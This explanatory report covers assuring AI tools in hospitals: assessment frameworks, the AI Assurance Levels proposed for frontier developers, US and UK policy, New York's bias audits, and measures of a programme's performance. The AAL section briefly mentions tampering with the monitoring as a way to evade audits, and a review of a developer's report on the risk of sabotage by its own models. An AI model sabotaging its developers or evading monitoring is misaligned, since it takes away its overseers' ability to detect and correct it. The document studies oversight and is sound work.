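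The fee should be fixed and paid regardless of what the group finds. Even so, a group that hopes for more work has a reason to please whoever hires it, so the board should choose and pay the group itself rather than leave this to the radiology department.

The department may see a draft to correct factual errors, and the final report should include any objections from the department and the group's replies. The board should receive the report at the same time as the department. Each recommendation needs an owner and a deadline. Two of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed suggested getting the organisation to commit to improving when an assessment finds weaknesses. The contract can include a second visit to check what the hospital has done and, where it has done nothing, find out why.

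### A prototype for assessing whole systems

An assessment of an entire AI system, from the original idea to its monitoring, needs a more elaborate method. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, have built a prototype with four parts:

- A responsibility matrix lists six groups of people, from leaders to affected communities, against the stages of a system's life. The assessor fills in how involved each group was at each stage.
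- An interview protocol contains questions for each group, such as what their responsibilities were and which tools or processes they used to meet them.
- A maturity matrix covers 41 topics. The assessor grades each one twice, once for the process the team followed and once for the outcome, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.
- A report template sets out the scope, the people interviewed, the material reviewed, the opinion and its basis, and recommendations taken from the next grade up.

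One topic is how a team responds to harm. A team that cannot switch off its model or roll it back is rated as lagging. The top grade requires real-time alerts, a tested rollback, defined roles, and logs of incidents and decisions.

The grades lead to one of four overall ratings:

| Rating | When the assessor gives it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Lack of access prevents the assessor from grading at least one topic |
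| 2 | At least one grade is lagging |
| 3 | No grade is lagging, but at least one is basic |
| 4 | Every grade is intermediate or industry-leading |

The worst grade decides the rating, which avoids the problem with averages but makes the rating sensitive to mistakes. With 82 grades, an assessor who wrongly marked a topic as lagging 1 per cent of the time would mark down an excellent system in 56 per cent of assessments, if the mistakes were independent. If the supplier of the brain-bleed tool withheld its training data, the tool would get a 1 however well it worked. A rating of 1 therefore means "unknown", much like an accountant's disclaimer, rather than "worse than 2".

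Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. Leaders had pushed for the tool to show that the firm was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. The development team had not adequately consulted the intended users, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing, and the firm never deployed it.

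The second system, at a public agency, was meant to improve how staff allocate housing assistance. It was still in testing when the researchers interviewed seven people, including three end-users. One end-user wanted concrete information about the model's effects on people but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the model, so current staff knew little about some of the early decisions.

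These trials suggest that interviews can expose a badly conceived project. They can't show that the prototype would expose an inaccurate system, because the researchers did not collect data, performance results or documents from either system. They therefore lacked the evidence needed for the outcome half of the maturity matrix. They also designed the matrix using the first trial and then applied it to the same tool, which made a poor fit unlikely. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities, and one housing end-user doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions.

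The researchers then interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance, who mostly found the framework comprehensive and easy to learn. One expert thought it too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Such interviews are a reasonable way to check whether the stages make sense, whether the wording is clear and whether anything obvious is missing.

But the experts judged the prototype from a ten-minute presentation and did not use it. Their approval is not evidence that two assessors would rate the same system alike, or that systems improve after an assessment. There were only six experts, recruited through personal contacts. Three had worked in financial services, two were lawyers at a car company and one worked for a non-profit, so none represented a hospital or public agency. If one expert in four would notice a certain flaw, there is an 18 per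 cent chance that all six would miss it.

Kim and colleagues describe the evidence as exploratory and call for long-term studies. Their funding came partly from NIST and from a centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services. A hospital could reasonably use the interview questions and report template now, but it should not treat the ratings as proven. If it can afford only one assessment, the researchers suggest doing it early, when problems are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there.

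### AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers

Most deployers could not commission an assessment of the company behind a leading general-purpose model, but they may be offered the results of one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for assessments of these companies. A level describes how much the auditors could check, not how safe the company is, so auditors at AAL-4 could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

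| Level | Access | Time and rough cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial view of the models' internal workings; samples of training logs; decision records; staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
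| AAL-3, high | Every model in full; any system, process or decision; relevant internal messages | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

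At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests on one system but take most of what the company tells them on trust. A typical conclusion would be that, in three weeks of testing, they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion has the same negative form as an accountant's limited assurance, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such work would not count as an audit in some other fields.

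At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, compare its written procedures with what staff say happens, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

AAL-3 removes most of the need for that trust. Auditors can examine the whole company, they review major decisions as they happen, and the certification lapses automatically when something important changes. Someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

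AAL-4 is meant to work even against a company determined to cheat. Several teams would check one another's conclusions, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting undisclosed computing power. The approach is modeled on arms control, and its designers think rival countries might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

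Practice at the end of 2025 was mostly below the first level. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Those with early access rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. Assessments were one-off snapshots of models, and Brundage and colleagues knew of none that explicitly examined a company's safety culture. Some companies did not name the evaluators they used. Developers could also change a model during an evaluation, or substitute a weaker version at busy times without telling the evaluator.

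However, government institutes in the US and UK had tested some models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, including passages removed from the public version. The paper counts this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

### What a deployer can take from its supplier's assessment

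Suppose the hospital's letter assistant runs on a frontier model, and the model's developer has an AAL-1 report. The hospital can learn from the report which version the auditors examined, what weaknesses they found and what they accepted without checking. If they found that the model tends to invent references, for example, the hospital would have good reason to add a check for invented facts to its own tests.

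The report cannot show how often the assistant leaves out a follow-up plan, because the auditors saw neither the hospital's prompt nor its patient records. An AAL-1 conclusion also goes out of date quickly, and the report may not cover the model in use if the developer has released a new version since. The conclusion applies to only one system, so the hospital shouldn't take it as a judgement on the whole company.

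A third company may have turned the frontier model into a letter-writing product. The hospital should ask that company for its own evidence, particularly about filters, data storage and how it handles updates to the underlying model.

For the brain-bleed tool, an outside laboratory's test could be more directly useful. If version 4.1 found 270 of 300 bleeds on scans from six hospitals, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate would be about 86 to 93 per cent. That would be a good reason to think the tool worth a local trial. The hospital could then spend more of its effort on the ageing scanner, which the laboratory probably didn't cover. The hospital would still need its own test, and the laboratory's result would not apply to version 4.2.

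In either case, the hospital should ask for the full report, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. A supplier that offers only a certificate or a one-page summary may have good reasons, but the hospital then can't check the scope or see which findings remain open.

### The UK's plan for an assurance profession

Finding a competent assessor can be difficult. The UK government counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024, but independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it. The government valued the market at about £1.01 billion in gross value added and estimated that it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption.

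In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government promised a fund for new assurance methods, a framework of the skills assessors need, and a consortium to work towards an AI assurance profession. The law firm Burges Salmon says the fund is worth £11 million and the plan includes guidelines on what information companies should share with assessors. These guidelines address assurance firms' complaint that clients withhold information the firms need.

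According to BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, the consortium's first-year tasks include a code of ethics and the skills framework, which should help make professional certification possible. Until certification exists, a British hospital can ask assessors for examples of earlier reports and the names of the people who will do the work.

### US proposals and the White House Accord

The United States has many proposals for outside assessment of AI but few settled rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, reviewed the proposals in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026). They include audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify models, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outside assessors placed inside AI companies.

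The private organisations, usually called independent verification organisations, appear in several bills. Under a federal draft from June 2026, a government centre for AI standards would license and oversee them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that the draft would require large developers to be audited twice a year and would shield the auditors from some liability. Congress has not passed the draft. The Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, which requires independent audits of the most powerful models. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that two California legislators are coordinating their bills on standards for such work.

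Another idea is to reward companies for volunteering. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a campaign by the non-profit Fathom for state schemes that give some legal immunity to companies that meet safety standards. This might persuade more companies to take part, but if the standards were weak, an injured person could lose a legal claim in return for very little added safety. CDT warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

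The most immediate change comes from the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to have an in-house safety team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

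Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A deployer that buys from one of these companies in January may find that the company has an auditor but no report yet. The deployer can still ask who the auditor is, what the scope and assurance level are, and whether customers will see the results.

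### How well the proposed remedies answer the objections

A company that pays its assessor usually also decides whether to rehire them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to provide accreditation, funding and independence. If such a body also assigned the assessors, companies could no longer choose a lenient one. A levy on AI companies would be a safer way to fund the clearinghouse than donations, which the companies could withdraw.

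Independence is of little use without access. An assessor with no ties to a company still can't find a risky internal system by testing the public product. Secure rooms, monitored laptops and confidentiality agreements can help, and companies already use them when they let a potential buyer inspect their records. These arrangements make it safer to share information but don't require anyone to share it. A customer has the most influence before it signs, so the hospital should put access for assessors in the purchase contract. For that reason, limited access seems to be a more urgent problem than payment for most deployers, and they can partly solve it themselves.

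Immature standards will take longer to fix. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Licences and professional qualifications can exclude incompetent assessors, but a competent assessor using a poor test will still get poor results. A legal duty can also come too early or cover too little. CDT cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour.

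On the other hand, assessors are unlikely to develop good standards without doing assessments. The problem is smaller for a tool like the hospital's, because experts can usually agree on whether a scan shows a bleed. It is greatest for general-purpose systems, where people disagree about which risks matter.

Readers cause some of the confusion by treating a certificate for one part of an organisation as approval of everything it does, which is an abstraction error. A standard report format would help, with an expiry date, and the scope and assurance level on the first page. Brundage and colleagues propose a regularly updated public tracker that shows each frontier company's auditor and latest conclusions.

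None of these remedies guarantees that anyone will act on the assessor's findings. Miranda Bogen, who formerly worked on responsible AI at Meta, believes that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). A hospital can give a supplier a reason to act by making contract renewal depend on fixing the serious problems the assessor finds.

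### Checklist for reading a report

1. **Type:** Is it a certificate for an organisation, a test of a product or an opinion on a claim?
2. **Subject:** Which version, settings, sites, patients and dates does it cover, and do they match yours?
3. **Exclusions:** What did the assessor leave out, and was that by choice or for lack of access?
4. **Independence:** Who chose the assessor, who paid, and what other business do they have together?
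5. **Criteria:** Who set the standard for success, and did they set it before seeing the results?
6. **Evidence:** What did the assessor test directly, what came from the company's own statements, and who picked the sample?
7. **Precision:** How many cases are behind each figure, and how wide is the interval?
8. **Wording:** Is the conclusion positive ("in our opinion"), negative ("nothing has come to our attention"), qualified ("except for") or missing?
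9. **Deception:** Could the assessor have noticed if the company had hidden something?
10. **Open findings:** Which problems remain, how did the company respond, and has anyone checked the fixes?
11. **Expiry:** What has changed since the assessment, and which changes would cancel the conclusion?
12. **Local work:** Which of your own claims does the report leave untested?

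## Checking whether the layers are carried out and whether they help

Writing usage guidance, testing tools and setting up monitoring takes a hospital hundreds of staff hours, and its board may reasonably ask how patients have benefited. Researchers have written much about what frameworks recommend, less about what organisations do, and very little about whether this helps anyone.

### What the frameworks recommend

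*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 frameworks published between November 2014 and March 2026. The search covered 10,175 records from eight academic databases, plus websites and reference lists. Of the 19 frameworks, 18 include validation or evaluation, 16 stress maintenance and monitoring, and 14 include education and training, the category closest to usage guidance.

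The frameworks differ on what monitoring involves. Two of those written for whole countries call for regular audits and reports, while two others call for a national system to track safety after tools go on sale. Four of those written for single organisations recommend regular checks for falling performance or changes in clinical outcomes. Only two recommend monitoring equity, economic impact and staff satisfaction as well.

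Alami and colleagues also scored each framework from 1 to 7 on how well it covers putting its advice into practice, including the resources needed and likely obstacles. Seventeen of the 19 scored 3 or less. Fourteen scored 3 or less on the methods used to develop them, and only six came from primary studies. Wide agreement among the frameworks is therefore weak evidence that the layers work, since the frameworks' writers may have drawn on the same ideas without testing them.

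*A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* (Vigeant, Tam and colleagues, 2026) compares CHAI's voluntary guide with a guideline from South Korea's science ministry. Seven experts, four in the United States and three in South Korea, scored the published documents from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive), then settled their differences by discussion.

| Dimension | CHAI guide | South Korean guideline |
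|---|---|---|
| Core principles | 4 | 5 |
| Coverage of a system's whole life | 4 | 5 |
| Practical tools | 4 | 3 |
| Governance | 3 | 5 |
| Range of people involved | 4 | 4 |
| Operational maturity | 2 | 4 |
| Public access to materials | 5 | 3 |

The South Korean guideline gives fuller directions for oversight after deployment, and legislation supports it. CHAI's templates are more detailed and easier to obtain. A hospital could use CHAI's model card, a standard summary of a tool, to supply much of the information required for the South Korean impact assessment.

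Small differences in the scores mean little. Two of the seven experts gave the South Korean guideline 3 for core principles and the other five gave it 5, yet the agreed score was 5. CHAI scored low for maturity because its guide was a draft with little uptake. Vigeant and colleagues did not test whether either document makes care safer.

### How many hospitals test their tools

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's survey of hospital IT. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses two years of that survey. In 2024, 51 per cent of non-federal acute hospitals responded, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent the rest. The figures below cover the 1,696 hospitals in 2023 and 1,587 in 2024 that used predictive AI, which estimates risks such as readmission.

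| Local check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 | Did not know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Performance after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

Hardly any hospitals said they did no checks, but many did not know whether they did any. For assurance, not knowing is almost as bad as not checking, because nobody can rely on a check they can't find. The survey also can't show how good the checks were, because a hospital that looked at 50 patients would give the same answer as one that ran a full evaluation with criteria fixed in advance.

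*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey. Among 1,752 hospitals that used predictive models, 46.7 per cent did all three checks for most or all of their models, and 32.6 per cent did none of them to that extent. If hospitals that did one check were no more likely to do the others, about 18 per cent would do all three and 8 per cent none. Hospitals therefore seem to have either a programme that covers everything or very little.

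Some hospitals may not know who developed their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hospitals unsure of this rose from 1.0 per cent in 2023 to 16.8 per cent in 2024. An increase this large may partly reflect a change in who filled in the survey. But a hospital that can't name a model's developer will not receive notice of updates to the model.

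Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, studied 2,203 hospitals and found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The study does not report local testing, for which the 2024 figures still appear to be the latest. The 2024 figures cover predictive models, so they are a poor guide to how hospitals now check tools that draft letters or notes.

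Hospitals that checked their predictive models most thoroughly were not the most likely to have adopted generative AI. In 2024, 40 per cent of those that did all three checks on most of their models already used it, compared with 61 per cent of those that did only one and 28 per cent of those that did none.

### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for racial and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

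In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their tools are covered. An outsider can't distinguish an employer with no covered tools from one that has ignored the law. The city could fix this by requiring employers with no covered tools to say so, much as US federal agencies must state when they have granted no waivers for high-impact AI.

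For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. For 25 reports from 2023, they found only 13 successors from 2024.

The audits centre on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

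Missing data make many of the ratios unreliable. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose the example above had another 50 applicants whose sex was unknown. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2. With this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8, compared with 28 per cent if the missing applicants resembled the known ones.

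Some audits provided almost no information about the tool. One used randomly generated scores for invented applicants. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The published audit may not show whose data it used.

US federal agencies publish more about their own AI, including annual lists of uses. The number of high-impact uses on a list depends on how the agency classifies them, as the VA's chat tools showed. Anyone checking a list should also read the entries the agency considers low-risk.

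### FAIR-AI in use

The triage process at a large US health system, described earlier, is part of a framework called FAIR-AI. To develop it, Wells and colleagues reviewed published advice, interviewed health system leaders, AI developers, care providers and patients, and then held a design workshop with leaders and AI experts. The interviewees wanted a person involved in any medical decision that used AI. They also wanted quick reviews, because they feared a slow process would leave the health system behind its competitors.

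Since the health system introduced FAIR-AI, reviewers have rated about half of the tools as low-risk. The framework therefore seems to save reviewers a lot of work, but this figure doesn't establish whether the ratings were right. The health system could check them by having a second team rate a random sample of the low-risk tools without seeing the original answers.

Reviewers also found that many tools lacked the evidence to support their use and needed more research or a pilot. This shows that the process can expose weak evidence before a tool goes live. Wells and colleagues say that reviewers must have the power to reject requests with inadequate documents, or they will lose time searching for the missing information.

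After launch, the leader responsible for each tool must regularly attest that its use still matches the approval, that the data and workflow have not changed substantially, and that the tool delivers the expected benefit. The leader also confirms that no unforeseen risks or concerns about new regulations have arisen. If the original review identified specific risks, the leader must state in the attestation how they will check those risks. For other tools, the attestation could be little more than a signature from the person who wanted the tool. An independent check of a few attestations each year would make them more credible.

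### Whether outcomes improve

No published study appears to test whether a full set of layers leads to fewer errors or better results for patients. Xu and colleagues found formal economic evaluations in only four of the 275 records they reviewed, and little about monitoring after deployment. They reviewed research on AI tools rather than assurance programmes, so they could have missed a relevant study.

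There is better evidence that individual checks find faults. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts how an outside evaluation of Epic's first sepsis model found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Finding a fault helps patients only if someone acts on it. Testing by government institutes in the US and UK comes closer to showing a benefit, because developers fixed problems that the institutes found in models before release, but nobody has measured how much harm those fixes prevented.

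New York's yearly audits of hiring tools don't clearly show whether the tools became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues compared the 13 pairs of reports from 2023 and 2024, but without version numbers they could not easily tell whether a tool had changed. Some of the later reports also appeared to reuse data from the earlier period.

A hospital that compares its incident reports from before and after it introduced monitoring may wrongly conclude that errors have increased. Suppose its AI tools cause ten serious errors in the year before, and staff notice two. The following year there are six errors, and the new monitoring detects five. Reported errors have risen from two to five, although the true number has fallen by 40 per cent. The hospital should instead measure errors the same way in both years, for example by having the same experts check a random sample of cases from each.

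The number of withdrawn tools is also ambiguous. Three withdrawals in a year could mean that monitoring works well or that the evaluations let bad tools through. The hospital needs to record why it withdrew each tool and whether an earlier test could have found the fault.

A convincing study needs a large sample when errors are rare. Suppose serious errors remain in 0.5 per cent of letters sent to patients, and researchers want to know whether the layers halve that rate. They would need about 9,400 letters with the layers and 9,400 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Checking them all would take about 1,250 hours at four minutes per letter. They would need even more letters if errors tended to cluster in particular clinics.

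A group of hospitals could share that work. They could introduce the layers one hospital at a time, in random order, and compare those that had started with those still waiting. This would be fairer than comparing hospitals that chose to set up a programme with those that did not, because the first group probably has more money and staff.

### Costs and the dispute over burden

Figures for the cost of a whole programme are scarce. Wells and colleagues say that FAIR-AI needs significant time and resources. Xu and colleagues note that economic evaluations of AI often project savings but leave out implementation costs, so a hospital may approve a tool without budgeting for the checks.

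The hospital in the example can estimate how much staff time its checks take. Its radiologists spent 100 hours setting the reference answers for the first 1,000 scans. Checking 300 drafted letters a month takes another 240 hours a year. These figures leave out meetings, IT work and investigating alarms.

Much of this work takes as long at a small hospital as at a large one. The emergency department takes about 7,300 head scans a year, so 100 hours comes to about 50 seconds per scan in the first year. At a hospital with a quarter as many scans, the same hours would come to more than three minutes per scan.

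Critics of demanding assurance schemes worry that small organisations will be unable to use AI. In 2024, 37 per cent of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86 per cent of those in larger systems, according to Chang and colleagues. Small and independent hospitals were also less likely to test models locally. But the choice of records supplier matters too. Ninety per cent of hospitals with the leading supplier used predictive AI, compared with half of the others, so these figures don't show that the cost of assurance kept independent hospitals from using it.

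Small hospitals may be more likely to use AI without enough checks than to go without it. Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, after allowing for other differences between them. They found no clear difference for generative AI.

Critics worry that light schemes produce only paperwork, and New York's experience supports that worry. One auditor there passed tools even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

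Regulators could address both concerns by asking small organisations for fewer documents but requiring some local evidence for each high-risk tool. Wells and colleagues suggest regional partnerships to review such tools at smaller health systems. They also warn that an organisation relying entirely on outside evaluations saves time but may inherit the evaluator's bias or conflicts of interest.

### Measuring a programme's own performance

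An organisation can check whether its own programme works without waiting for national research. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* offers health systems tiers for assessing their governance and setting targets. A hospital also needs to measure which problems its programme catches and which it misses.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
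|---|---|---|
| Uses inventoried | Find 50 uses by asking staff, then look for each in the register | Staff may hide the riskiest uses |
| Evaluations done on time | Share of high-risk uses evaluated before launch | A poor evaluation counts as much as a good one |
| Triage errors | Share of low-risk ratings that a second team would raise | Both teams may share the same assumptions |
| Time from alarm to action | Median and longest time until someone fixes the fault or stops the tool | Alarms still open may be left out |
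| Planted faults caught | Faults caught ÷ faults planted | Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones |
| Staff time | Hours spent on each use, including investigations | Fewer hours may mean less careful checks |

To check the inventory, the hospital must take its sample of AI uses from a source other than the register, or coverage will always be 100 per cent. If 35 of the 50 uses that staff describe are in the register, estimated coverage is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 56 to 81 per cent. The hospital can send the 15 missing uses to triage, which makes them more useful than the percentage.

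The median response time to alarms can hide a serious delay. If staff deal with nine alarms within two hours but a tenth sounds on a Saturday and waits 40 hours, the median will still be two hours or less, so the board should also see the longest time. The hospital should separately record how long each fault lasted before the alarm, because a fall in the brain-bleed tool's sensitivity can take more than a month to detect. In that case, cutting the response time from a day to an hour would hardly reduce the number of patients affected.

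A tester could check monitoring directly by planting faults in a copy of the system without telling the monitoring staff. The tester could remove a batch of scans, change the alert setting or delete some flags. The copy must have no connection to patient care, and someone should be ready to end the exercise if a real alarm sounds.

The results can also give a rough estimate of how many real faults remain:

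estimated real faults = real faults found × faults planted ÷ planted faults caught

If staff catch 18 of 20 planted faults and also find nine real ones, the estimated total of real faults is 9 × 20 ÷ 18 = 10, so about one remains unfound. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, but they are often harder, so the true number may well be higher. The tester should include some subtle faults and copy others from incidents elsewhere.

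Any of these measures can become less reliable once managers set targets for it. If the hospital rewards staff for closing alarms quickly, some may close them without finding the cause. The hospital can guard against this by counting how many closed alarms recur within a month.
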